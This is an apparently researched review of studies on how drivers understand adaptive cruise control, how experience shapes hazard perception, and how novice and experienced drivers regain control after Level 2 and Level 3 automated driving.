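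The drivers' actions are harder to reconcile with what they had learned. The better-informed group switched ACC off in 15.6% of the common edge cases and 20.3% of the rare ones, while the other group switched it off in 25.8% of the common ones. Some drivers may have left ACC on but watched closely, ready to brake. Groups this small could also differ by chance. Still, the study gives no evidence that people who scored better on the questionnaire were readier to take over. Neither the group nor the number of sessions was related to how well drivers controlled the car after switching ACC off.

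### Six months with a new car

On the road, unlike in a simulator, drivers encounter instructive failures only by chance. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022) describes what 39 people learned about ACC from ordinary use. They were aged 25 to 65, had driven for at least three years, and had recently bought their first car with ACC. They took a knowledge test at the start, after two, four, eight and sixteen weeks, and after six months.

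The drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control (ACC) improved, mainly because they learned more about where it fails. They gained much less new knowledge of its functions. This is encouraging because drivers need to know the system's limits in an emergency.

But only drivers whose knowledge was good improved between the first test and the last, and some of those with poor knowledge got worse. One subgroup combined poor knowledge with high confidence, which the researchers found the most worrying result. After six months of use, these drivers had evidently still not discovered that they were wrong, perhaps because ACC had coped with every situation they met.

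The misconceptions that survive seem mostly to be beliefs that the system will handle situations beyond its limits. The researchers note that drivers often know these limits less well than the rest of the system, and recommend that training concentrate on them. Some misunderstandings are more basic. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, report that many drivers misjudge the automation in their own cars.

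Drivers who score better on a questionnaire may also drive more safely. An earlier experiment, described in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, compared people with strong and weak mental models of ACC. When ACC failed to respond to an edge case, those with strong mental models switched it off sooner and kept a safer distance, although in at least one event the groups did not differ in how soon they switched it off.

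At the end of their six months, the new owners drove through a similar set of edge cases in a simulator. They understood ACC better than the earlier group that had received only nominal training, but less well than the one trained thoroughly. Their driving also fell between that of the two groups, so knowledge and safe driving were linked at the group level. Among the owners, however, a driver's knowledge score did not predict how that driver would respond. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, which the pandemic had reduced further.

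This result and Beggiato's road study together suggest that trust settles long before knowledge is complete. The fifteen drivers in Beggiato's study reached a stable and fairly high level of trust in under four hours, while many of the new owners still had important things to learn after half a year. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and questionnaires, but the gap between hours and months is large.

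### Limits that drivers never meet

Drivers can also lose knowledge as they gain experience. The fifteen drivers on Beggiato's route had all read about ACC's limits in the manual, but over ten drives, the limits they did not encounter tended to disappear from their mental models.

*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's doctoral thesis, reports a simulator experiment on how drivers learn to use adaptive cruise control (ACC). Fifty-one drivers in three matched groups drove the same 56 km of motorway with an identical ACC three times in six weeks. Beforehand, one group received a correct description of the system, another received an idealised description that omitted its problems, and the third received a description that warned of problems that never occurred.

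All three groups came to understand ACC more accurately as they used it, but their trust developed differently. Trust grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though they saw ACC fail, and it also grew from a lower starting point among the drivers given false warnings. It fell from drive to drive among those who had read the idealised description, and did not recover. Failures did lasting damage to trust only when drivers had not known about them in advance.

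The drivers also worked on a visual task throughout each drive, and the researchers counted how often they completed it. A driver who expects trouble should put such a task aside for a while. The correctly informed drivers did this in situations that ACC might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description started to do so only after ACC had failed once, which could be too late on a real road. Drivers given false warnings began to relax as early as the second drive, when the problems they had read about did not appear.

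Drivers in the simulator were right to forget these warnings, because they were false. But a driver cannot tell a false warning from a true one about a situation that has not yet come up. Someone who reads that ACC may not brake for a stationary vehicle, and then drives for a year without meeting one, will have had the same experience whether the warning was true or false.

In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) tested regular users of ACC and non-users in a simulator where the system failed to deal with a stationary vehicle. In both groups, the risk of a collision was higher with ACC than without it. How well the regular users reacted depended on their mental model of the system but not on their trust in it.

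Differences in practice probably explain why this result differs from that of Larsson and colleagues, who found that regular users coped better with cut-ins. Cars cut in often on busy roads, so regular ACC users become practised at dealing with them. A stationary vehicle in a fast lane is rare, and a driver can use ACC for years without having to brake for one.

More reliable systems may make this problem worse. According to Larsson, Winner estimated that ACC picked the wrong vehicle to follow about once an hour, and suggested that such mistakes are useful because drivers who occasionally have to intervene stay prepared to do so. A system that errs once a year gives its driver almost no practice at intervening. Other driving habits can also worsen during this time. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a four-week trial on the road, found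 that distraction and hands-free driving increased in two of the three groups.

One way to fill the gap is to have drivers experience rare failures in a simulator, which is much safer than waiting for them to happen on the road. Beggiato's thesis also recommends a cheaper method, reminding drivers of the system's limits from time to time on the car's display. These reminders would also reach confident owners who know little about the system and are the least likely to go back to the manual.

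## Spotting hazards after the car has been driving

Knowing that ACC may not brake for a stationary vehicle helps only drivers who notice in time that there could be one ahead. People learn to notice such hazards mainly by driving, and new drivers are bad at it. *HazAPP* (O'Neal, Mucciolo and colleagues, 2026) cites research that attributes more than 45% of novice drivers' crashes to a failure to anticipate and respond to a hazard.

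Much of the research concerns latent hazards, which are dangers that have not appeared yet but that a driver can foresee from clues. A typical example is a truck stopped just before a pedestrian crossing, which may hide someone about to step out. Nothing at the truck's front edge attracts the eye, so a driver who glances there has probably thought of the pedestrian. Researchers therefore treat such glances as a sign that the driver has understood the situation.

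### Where novices and experienced drivers look

Robbins and Chapman (2019), in *How does drivers’ visual search change as a function of experience?*, reviewed 18 eye-tracking studies of ordinary driving and pooled the results of the 13 that reported enough data. Their novices were learners and drivers with up to three years of driving after passing the test. Novices scanned less widely from side to side than experienced drivers, but the two groups did not differ overall in how long their eyes rested on each point, how many points they looked at, or how far their gaze moved up and down.

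The pooled results do not show that experienced drivers spend less time looking at each point or look at more points, as would be expected if they took in what they see faster. Experience therefore seems to affect where people look more than how fast they look. Robbins and Chapman point out that an experienced driver may look at a part of the scene with nothing striking in it, knowing that hazards tend to come from there. They also describe a simulator experiment by Alberti and others in which only experienced drivers used a wider view of the road, so a study with a narrow screen may hide some of the benefit of experience.

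Experienced drivers also look further ahead. Lehtonen, Lappi and colleagues (2014) had nine novices and nine experienced drivers drive an instrumented car along a rural road four times in each direction, and analysed their eye movements in six curves. The experienced drivers spent less time looking at the road directly ahead and more looking across the curve to where the road led. The researchers suggest that people learn to steer partly by peripheral vision, which frees their gaze for planning.

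In a simulator experiment with 16 experienced and 16 novice drivers, He and Donmez (2020) found that experienced drivers looked more at cues to what was about to happen in traffic and more often acted in anticipation. Darkness may widen the gap between the two groups. Lee and colleagues cite a simulator study by Asadamraji and others in which hazard perception was 35% lower after dark than by day among experienced drivers, and 67% lower among novices.

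It would be too simple, though, to say that drivers scan more and more widely as they gain experience. Arutyunova, Burashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving*, recorded the gaze of 380 drivers in a simulator and 241 others on city streets. They used two measures from information theory. Stationary gaze entropy measures how widely a driver's looks are spread:

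H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of looks that go to region i. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next look from the current one:

H(next | current) = −Σ p(i) Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

where p(j|i) is the probability that a look at region i is followed by one at region j. Suppose a driver divides looks equally among the road ahead, the two door mirrors and the dashboard. The stationary entropy is then 2 bits. If the driver always checks them in the same order, the transition entropy is zero, because anyone who knows the current look can predict the next. If the next look is equally likely to go to any of the other three, it is about 1.58 bits.

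Both in the simulator and on the road, drivers with more years of experience had higher transition entropy but lower stationary entropy, meaning their glances were less predictable and less spread out. This appears to contradict the pooled result.

The results may differ because the studies covered drivers at different stages of experience. Robbins and Chapman compared drivers with less than three years of experience to those with more. Everyone in the newer study had held a licence for at least a year, and half had held one for 20 years or more. Drivers may widen their search in the first few years and narrow it later, once they know where to look. Age could also explain the difference, since the most experienced drivers were mostly older. The evidence on these measures also conflicts, as Arutyunova and colleagues cite earlier work by Chung and others in which experienced drivers had higher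 values on both.

Neither measure records whether the driver looked towards a hazard. *Eyes on the Road* (2026), a study of motorcyclists' gaze in Indian traffic, notes that experienced drivers often detect hazards without looking straight at them, so even counting direct looks may underestimate what they have noticed. This is less of a problem with latent hazards, because peripheral vision cannot pick up a pedestrian who is still out of sight. However, a driver could still slow down for the truck without looking at its front edge.

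### Eight seconds for younger drivers

When a Level 3 car hands back control, a driver who has been looking away has to work out what is around the car. Earlier researchers mostly judged these handovers by how soon people reacted and how steadily they then drove, but a driver can hold the wheel steady without realizing that a truck ahead is hiding a crossing.

*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) measured how long drivers need to regain situation awareness after the car has been driving. In a simulator at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, some participants drove themselves throughout. The others let the car drive for a minute or more while they worked on a task inside it, and were told not to look up. Then, 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, a tone signalled them to take over. An eye tracker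 recorded whether drivers anticipated the hazard.

In a study of drivers aged 18 to 22, those who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had four seconds to readjust after the car had been driving. Drivers needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as if they had been driving all along.

These times correspond to long distances on a fast road:

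| Time from alert to hazard | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 56 m | 122 m |
| 6 seconds | 83 m | 183 m |
| 8 seconds | 111 m | 244 m |
| 12 seconds | 167 m | 367 m |

If the eight-second figure also holds at motorway speed, a young driver who takes over at 110 km/h will travel about 250 metres before being as alert to latent hazards as someone who never stopped driving. The car cannot always alert the driver eight seconds before a hazard, because its sensors may have nothing to detect yet. It could prompt the driver to start watching the road eight seconds before handing over control, but only when the handover is predictable that far ahead, as at the end of a stretch of road where the system works.

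Eight seconds is a rough figure. The researchers tested no time between six and eight seconds, so drivers could have recovered anywhere in that range. Recovery could also take longer, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest difference between drivers who had eight seconds and those who had driven throughout. The participants had deliberately not looked up at all, so Level 3 drivers who glance at the road now and then may need less time.

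### Middle-aged drivers recovered sooner

The same team suspected that the figure applied only to inexperienced drivers, because experienced drivers anticipate hazards better in ordinary driving and so may need less time to do so after a period of automation (Wright, Samuel and colleagues, 2016, *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness*).

In *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) tested middle-aged drivers with the same alert times used earlier with younger drivers, and included a group who drove manually throughout. The middle-aged drivers anticipated more hazards overall than the younger drivers had. They also needed less time to become as aware of the situation as people driving manually.

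This evidence is about driving experience, not experience with the system. Nobody could buy a Level 3 car in 2016, so neither group can have had much practice with one. It usefully complements the Polish road test, which compared only experience with the system.

The paper's title attributes the difference to experience, but the groups also differed in age, which could have contributed. For *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control* (2020), a later report from the same university, Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose young participants because they are especially prone to distraction in the car and may trust automation more, having grown up with technology. If that is right, the younger drivers in 2016 may have been slower to stop their task when the tone sounded, and lack of driving practice would be only part of the explanation. Quicker reflexes are unlikely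 to explain the middle-aged drivers' better performance, since reactions tend, if anything, to slow with age.

The novice and experienced drivers were also tested in separate experiments, so any change between the experiments could look like an effect of experience. It would have been better to test both groups together, with the same recruitment and the same people scoring the eye-tracking videos.

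The claim that the older group recovered faster needs particular care, because it depends on when each group stopped differing from its own manual drivers. To show that one group recovers faster, researchers have to directly compare how far each group falls short of its manual drivers. In an invented example, younger drivers anticipate 70% of hazards when they drive throughout and 50% after a six-second alert, while middle-aged drivers anticipate 85% and 70%. Only the younger drivers' shortfall of 20 points is statistically significant, but it is just five points larger than the middle-aged drivers' shortfall. That difference could easily be chance, so these results wouldn't show that middle-aged drivers recover faster.

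Experience is still a good explanation for why middle-aged drivers anticipated more hazards overall, since this fits research on ordinary driving. The evidence that experience also speeds up recovery after automation is weaker. An experiment with people in their thirties, half of whom had recently passed their driving test, would be a better way to test whether it does.

### More time, or a picture of the hazard

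*Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time* (2018), from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, better isolates the effect of warning time. Vlakveld and others randomly assigned fifty people to receive a takeover request either four or six seconds before they had to resume driving. The participants played a computer game on a tablet while the simulated car drove. The trip took about 45 minutes and included eight latent hazards, none of which developed into an emergency.

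Drivers with four seconds looked at 29% of the eight hazards on average (about two), and those with six seconds looked at 47% (about four). The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01, with 43 people in the analysis). Because drivers were randomly assigned to four or six seconds, it is reasonable to conclude that the extra time caused the improvement.

Even with six seconds, drivers missed about half the hazards. It isn't clear how much of this was due to automation, because nobody drove the route manually throughout, and people miss latent hazards in ordinary driving too. The times are also not quite equivalent to those in Massachusetts, because SWOV counted the seconds until the driver had to resume control, whereas Samuel and colleagues counted them until the hazard.

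The institute had already studied the effect without automation. In *An empirical exploration of the impact of transition of control*, Vlakveld, Vissers and colleagues (2015) used a short task to interrupt people who were looking for hazards in traffic videos. The results indicated that the task briefly reduced their awareness of latent hazards. This suggests that part of the problem at Level 3 is the interruption, which would also affect anyone who looks up from a phone.

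Knodler and colleagues also alerted drivers about six seconds before the hazard but got a very different result. Their 21 participants averaged 20.6 years of age and just under four years of driving experience. Each completed eight simulator drives in which they played solitaire, read, held a mock phone conversation or did nothing while the car drove. The alert came about 90 metres before the hazard, at roughly 35 mph.

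| Activity while the car drove | Average time looking away from the road | Hazards perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Playing solitaire on a tablet | 51.2 s | 95.7% |
| Reading on a tablet | 47.8 s | 95.7% |
| Mock phone conversation | 16.2 s | 92.0% |
| No task | 11.5 s | 91.7% |

None of the tasks significantly affected how many hazards drivers perceived, not even the phone conversation, which drivers rated the most mentally demanding. The researchers concluded that six seconds is enough for drivers to take back control and become aware of their surroundings, even after a distraction.

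That conclusion is hard to accept as a general rule, because the alert included a picture of the coming hazard, so drivers did not have to work out from clues what to look for. Knodler and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a test without the picture. Some of the hazards, such as a roundabout and a set of roadworks, were also hard to overlook, and the researchers counted a hazard as perceived if the driver glanced at it. Scores were above 90% in every condition, which left little room for a difference to show.

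Telling young drivers what is ahead may make up for some of their inexperience. A car could warn them of a hazard that is on its map, such as a crossing or a roundabout, or one that its sensors have detected. It could not warn them of a pedestrian whom neither the map nor the sensors reveal, and an experienced driver's foresight is most useful for hazards of this kind. Separate experiments have studied gaze training, which aims to teach new drivers to foresee such hazards themselves.

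### Watching without a takeover request

Drivers using Level 2 automation are supposed to keep watching the road, so in principle they have no awareness to rebuild, but they may also get no alert. In a simulator study by Lee and colleagues, 48 participants each drove on a city road at 30 mph, by day and after dark. Each drove twice manually and twice with a hands-off Level 2 system that could not respond to any hazard.

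Every drive included six events, two versions of each of three situations: a pedestrian walked out of an alley on the left, a pedestrian walked out of an alley on the right, or an oncoming car signalled a turn across the driver's path. In one version, the pedestrian crossed the road or the car turned, and the driver had to act to avoid a crash. In the other, the pedestrian stopped half a metre short of the road or the car waited.

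Drivers first looked at the hazards about equally early in both modes. The one exception was the pedestrian who stopped on the left, whom drivers looked at sooner with automation. The researchers suspect this was a chance result, because up to that moment the pedestrian had behaved exactly like the one who crossed, and drivers had looked at that one no sooner with automation.

They acted at different times. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering response relative to when the hazard became real, such as when the pedestrian began to cross.

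| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-off Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

The delay with automation was between 0.6 and just over 1 second, and a car at 30 mph travels 9 to 14 metres in that time. All three differences are statistically significant.

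Drivers were also much less likely to take precautions with automation on. The researchers' statistical model implies that by day, a typical driver in manual mode braked or steered for about half of the pedestrians who turned out to stop, but for only about one in eight with automation on. When driving manually, people slowed down in case the pedestrian crossed, but with automation they tended to wait to see whether the pedestrian would.

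Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may have expected the car to respond even though they had heard that it could not, as some did in the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues. Or they may have needed time to get their hands back to the wheel.

The set-up of the experiment may also have contributed to the delay. The researchers told drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible, and any touch of the brake switched it off, so drivers had a reason not to slow down for a pedestrian who might stop, which they would not have had in manual driving. The measure of a response may also have exaggerated the difference, because it counted any steering movement of more than two degrees, and someone who is already steering will sometimes make one without reacting to a hazard. These problems make the exact size of the delay uncertain, but they probably don't account for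 all of it, since the researchers found late responses to all three hazards that required action.

These results do not show that drivers foresee latent hazards equally well with automation. The pedestrians were walking in plain view, and movement attracts the eye whether or not the driver is thinking ahead. Noticing that a parked truck might hide a pedestrian is harder. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study of latent hazards by Samuel and others as one of several that found no major difference in hazard perception between manual and Level 2 driving. But their own drives lasted only about nine minutes, with an event roughly every minute, and a commuter who meets no hazard for an hour may not keep looking as carefully.

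The study's participants were 25 to 63 years old and had held a licence for at least three years, so all of them were experienced by the cut-off that Robbins and Chapman used. They still acted late. Years of driving may help people see a hazard coming, but evidently do not ensure that they act on it in time while a system is driving. The study did not include a novice group, so it is unknown how less experienced drivers would have done. They might see the hazard later and then also wait for the car to deal with it.

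A gaze-tracking camera would have recorded much the same first looks from drivers who braked early and drivers who braked late. Monitoring at Level 2 therefore has to include deciding whether to step in. The safest rule for drivers is probably to brake whenever they would have braked without the system, even if the pedestrian then stops at the kerb and they have to switch the automation back on.

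## How novice and experienced drivers take back control

A driver using Level 3 automation may look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request, which usually leaves a few seconds to act. Driving experience could help people respond sooner or handle the car better once they have responded, and most of the evidence supports better handling.

### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway while the driver reads. The car detects a crash in its lane that it cannot handle, and beeps. The driver looks up, finds the crash, checks the mirrors, and moves both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. The driver then decides whether to brake or change lanes, carries out the manoeuvre, and makes smaller and smaller corrections until the car is steady again.

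Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually take this to be the moment when the wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. The time left for the manoeuvre is then

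time left = time budget − takeover time

Many experiments use a time budget of seven seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 194 metres. In a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and others that the review cites, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds. A driver who takes that long has 4.28 seconds and 119 metres left. Some drivers take much longer, so a budget that suits the average driver may leave them almost no time.

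Takeover quality is how well the driver controls the car after the first input. A fast takeover can still be poor if the driver brakes hard, which is uncomfortable and forces the driver behind to react (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*).

The steps of a takeover also overlap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded the eye movements, arm muscle activity and steering of 15 drivers in a simulator, who had 4 or 5 seconds to avoid an obstacle. Drivers began to steer before they had finished looking around, and this overlap was longest for novices. Drivers hardly steered in the first second after the takeover request, then tended to steer too much until about six seconds after it, and became steadier after that.

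| Measure | Novice drivers (4) | Intermediate drivers (6) | Skilled drivers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent steering before the driver had finished looking around | 2.5–3.5 s | 1.5–2.5 s | 1–1.5 s |
| Time until the arm muscles worked together steadily | 9.3–10.8 s | 7.2–8.6 s | 5.8–7.2 s |
| Time until the driver looked a normal distance ahead again | 10.8–15.7 s | 8.2–13.7 s | 7.2–11.3 s |

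Drivers had only 4 or 5 seconds before they reached the obstacle. Even the skilled drivers needed longer than that to regain steady control, so everyone had to avoid the obstacle while still unsteady. The differences between the groups are large, but with only four novices, they could partly reflect the habits of one or two people. The times also depend on how steady control is defined. In an earlier experiment by Merat and others, drivers needed about 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car.

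### Experience, time budget and a visual task

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Are novice drivers competent to take over control*, compared 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. They gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds to take over, and also tested the effect of a visual search task that took their eyes off the road.

Novices were considerably less stable than experienced drivers when avoiding the hazard, mainly in speed control rather than steering. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how soon they switched off the automation, in takeover time, or in how close they came to colliding with whatever was ahead.

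The researchers measured that last outcome by the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A driver 90 metres from a stationary car and travelling towards it at 30 metres per second has 3 seconds. If the driver brakes to 15 metres per second by the time the gap is 60 metres, the time to collision rises to 4 seconds, even though the stationary car is closer.

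Novices may therefore have kept the same margin as experienced drivers by braking harder. De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024) support this reading in *Once a driver, always a driver*, where they report that the more experienced drivers in Chen's experiment had a lower maximum deceleration. Novices were no closer to hitting the obstacle, but if they did brake harder, a driver following them on a real road would have had less time to react, so the finding that inexperience did not raise the risk of a collision would be incomplete. With 24 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in the risk of hitting the obstacle.

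More surprisingly, the visual task made experienced drivers much less stable but had no such effect on novices, so experienced drivers who had looked away from the road were no steadier than novices. One explanation is that experienced drivers who have been watching the traffic know which cars are nearby and what those cars are likely to do, so they can plan a smooth manoeuvre. After looking away, they have to act on incomplete information, as novices may do even when they have been watching.

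This result is discouraging for Level 3, whose main attraction is that drivers can look away. If it holds generally, driving experience helps least when people use the system as intended. It also fits the evidence that drivers need several seconds to start anticipating hazards again after automated driving. However, other experiments have found that experience gives some benefit to drivers who had been reading or watching a video.

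### Experience and traffic density

In *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (2026), Dai, Han and colleagues tested 26 novice and 25 experienced drivers in a moving simulator. The drivers faced two conflicts during Level 3 automated driving, in traffic of 10 or 30 vehicles per kilometre. The team was from Xiamen University of Technology in China and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

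Experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and had lower lateral acceleration, which is the sideways acceleration produced by steering. Drivers can reduce it considerably by taking slightly longer over a lane change. If sideways acceleration rises and falls smoothly as a sine wave, its peak is

a = 2πW/T²

where W is the distance the car moves sideways and T is the time the lane change takes. Moving 3.5 metres in four seconds produces a peak of about 1.4 metres per second squared. Doing it in two seconds produces 5.5, four times as much and more than half the acceleration of gravity. A driver who swerves like that has little grip to spare, especially on a wet road.

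Dai and colleagues found that experience helped with steering, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it helped mainly with speed control. The difference may come from the hazards, because a hazard that drivers can avoid by braking reveals little about how they swerve. The groups in the two studies may not have been comparable either. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of studies of where drivers look, researchers often compare people who have driven for a year or less with taxi drivers or people who have driven for 4 to 15 years. One study compared beginners who averaged 24 hours of solo driving with instructors who had taught for more than nine years.

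Dai and colleagues also found that drivers took over sooner in denser traffic, and describe this as potentially protective. Earlier studies found the opposite. In an experiment by Körber and others, cited in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Dai and colleagues suggest that differences in driving culture may explain the discrepancy. Drivers may also have felt more urgency with cars all around them and acted before checking properly. Taking over sooner protects drivers only if they use the extra time to control the car well.

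Takeover time also does not measure the driver's posture. The same researchers identified taking over with one hand and turning the wheel sharply as risky postures because they may leave the driver badly positioned relative to the airbag.

### Eight seconds and two faster cars

Schnebelen and colleagues gave drivers a harder decision. Participants read scrolling text for about six minutes while the simulated car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead moved left and revealed a stationary one, which triggered the takeover request. Two cars were approaching from behind in the left lane at 120 km/h. Both were visible in the mirror at first, but the nearer one entered the blind spot three seconds after the request, so drivers had five seconds from the end of the text to see it and judge its speed.

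Drivers could merge between the two faster cars, slow down and change lanes behind both, or stop. Of the 63 drivers who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and then changed lanes behind the second car, while 22 merged between the two. Most of the 50 who crashed avoided the obstacle but steered into the first of the faster cars.

A rough calculation suggests that few of them needed faster reactions. At 110 km/h, the eight-second budget gave them 244 metres. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond travels 76 metres before braking, and moderate braking at 4 metres per second squared stops the car in another 117, leaving about 50 metres. Drivers needed to realise that the left lane was not clear, or at least to brake until they knew whether it was.

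The researchers recruited 118 people and analysed data from 113. They excluded the other five because of technical problems or improper manoeuvres, such as swerving onto the emergency lane, losing control or not responding at all. Some of the worst takeovers may therefore be missing from the results.

### What predicted success

The table shows how much the odds of success changed when a driver scored one standard deviation higher on each of the five measures in the researchers' best model, with the other four held constant.

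| Measure | Change in the odds of success |
|---|---|
| Spatial working memory | +56% |
| Hand–eye coordination | +42% |
| Distance driven per year | +24% |
| Ability to ignore distracting information | −30% |
| Ability to stop an action already under way | −34% |

Schnebelen and colleagues describe these figures as changes in the probability of success, but the coefficients of a logistic model like theirs apply to the odds, which makes a considerable difference. The average driver in the experiment had odds of 63 to 50, or a 56% chance of success. Driving about 17,600 km more per year (one standard deviation) raises that chance to about 61%, and a one-standard-deviation increase in spatial working memory raises it to about 66%.

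Spatial working memory is the ability to keep track of where things are for a few seconds. The researchers tested it by lighting up squares on a grid one after another and asking participants to repeat the sequence, which grew longer until they failed. Drivers in the simulator similarly had to combine glances at the mirror and the road into one picture, and remember a car after it had disappeared into the blind spot. Drivers who avoided a collision also recalled the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles better afterwards, which fits this explanation.

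To explain the surprising negative results for self-control, the researchers suggest that people who were good at shutting out distractions also shut out the road while reading, and were then slow to switch their attention back to it. This is plausible, but they would need eye-tracking data to confirm it.

The model predicted the outcome correctly for about 71% of the drivers, compared with about 56% if it had predicted that everyone would succeed. It correctly classified 50 of the 63 successful drivers but only 30 of the 50 who crashed, so it is a poor way to identify people who should not use a Level 3 car.

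The researchers compared all 32,767 possible combinations of their fifteen measures and kept the five-measure combination that performed best. It would probably do worse with drivers outside the study, because a search that wide will find some combinations that fit by luck. The researchers checked the result by shuffling the data 10,000 times, and no shuffled version did as well, but they shuffled only the five measures they had already selected. A stricter check would have repeated the whole search after each shuffle.

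Annual distance was also useful only in combination with the other measures, because on its own it did not distinguish the drivers who crashed from those who did not. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the value of regular practice than it appears from the model alone.

### Driving style before and after a takeover

How drivers behave after a takeover partly reflects how they normally drive. De Winter and colleagues tested this with 38 Porsche employees aged up to 40, half of them 20 or younger. The participants first drove manually in a simulator, following other cars, overtaking lorries and driving through curves. In a later session, which most did on another day, they watched a comedy series while the car drove, and took over six times, with 5, 7 or 20 seconds' notice, to avoid roadworks.

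Drivers who had left long gaps when following a car slowed down more after a takeover request (correlation −0.45). Those who had changed lanes slowly in manual driving also tended to do so after a request (0.66). When the researchers controlled for experience, using a score based on a questionnaire, the first correlation strengthened slightly to −0.54 and the second fell to 0.48. Experience therefore accounts for part of the similarity in lane changes, but people with the same experience still differ in how cautiously they drive.

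The more experienced drivers changed lanes more gradually, both in manual driving and after a takeover. The researchers think this reflects skill, because the simulated sports car responded sharply to steering and was easy to oversteer. These drivers had been watching a video, so the result suggests that looking away does not always cancel the benefit of experience, although it did in the study by Chen and colleagues. Perhaps drivers lose track of the traffic when they look away but keep their feel for the car. The most experienced participants were probably also older, which may have affected the result, though the age limit reduced that problem.

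A slow lane change is not always better, because with a 5-second time budget it may leave too little room. A driver who changes lanes slowly out of habit would need to act differently in an emergency.

### Why control improves more than speed

The first response to a takeover request is close to a reflex. When the beep sounds, a newly licensed driver can grab the wheel as fast as anyone. The review by Liang and colleagues cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations. In the Porsche experiment, too, the time until drivers first moved the wheel was only weakly related to how they drove.

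The later steps depend more on what drivers have learned. They have to judge whether a gap is large enough, how hard to brake, and how the car will respond when they turn the wheel at speed. People practise all of this in ordinary driving, but few have practised responding to a takeover request. Training can provide this system experience, which seems to speed up the response. Schnebelen and colleagues cite the meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and others as showing that people who have taken over before do so sooner.

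Experienced drivers may also choose not to hurry. When drivers in the Porsche experiment had 20 seconds, some changed lanes at once and others waited. A driver who uses the available time to check the mirror again will have a longer takeover time than one who swerves immediately, but may well be safer. Average takeover times can therefore fail to show an advantage of experience.

Another possible reason is that driving takes less effort with practice, which leaves more attention for an unexpected problem. Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied this spare capacity, the difference between what drivers feel able to do and what the situation seems to demand. They had 57 people take back control nine times in a simulator, with seven seconds' notice. According to Liang and colleagues, good situation awareness mainly helped drivers respond sooner, while spare capacity had more effect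 on the quality of the takeover.

But it is less clear whether experience gives drivers more spare capacity. Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, used the same experiment to predict each driver's spare capacity, and divided 100 points among the predictors by influence. Traffic density received 37 points, an anxious style of taking over 19, and trust in the automation 15. Distance driven in the past year received less than one. However, drivers rated their own capacity, so an overconfident novice could have scored as high as a skilled driver.

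Measuring each of the abilities involved would help. In a Polish study, *Age and experience in driving a vehicle and psychomotor skills*, Ucińska, Odachowska and colleagues (2021) emphasise reaction time, hand–eye coordination and speed of decision as abilities that matter for road safety. They also note that few researchers have examined how age and driving experience affect when and how people take control of an automated car. If age slows a driver's reactions while experience improves the driver's decisions, comparing takeover times alone will reveal only the slower reactions.

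The evidence that experience does not affect how quickly drivers take back control is also weaker than it looks. De Winter and colleagues note that a person's reaction time varies a great deal from one trial to the next, so researchers need to average several trials to get a reliable figure. An experiment with one or two takeovers per driver could easily miss a small difference.

### Years of licence or distance driven

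The number of years a driver has held a licence is easy to record but is a poor measure of practice. Someone who passed the test twenty years ago but rarely drives counts as very experienced. Years with a licence also increase with age, so the effects of ageing may hide a benefit of practice. This could be one reason why Schnebelen and colleagues' model included neither age nor years with a licence.

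The Delft researchers ran into the same problem. They calculated a variance inflation factor for each characteristic, which measures how well the others predict it:

VIF = 1/(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of its variation that the other characteristics account for. For years of driving the factor was 24.6, so R² was about 0.96. The other characteristics, chiefly age, already contained almost everything that years of driving could add, and the researchers left it out.

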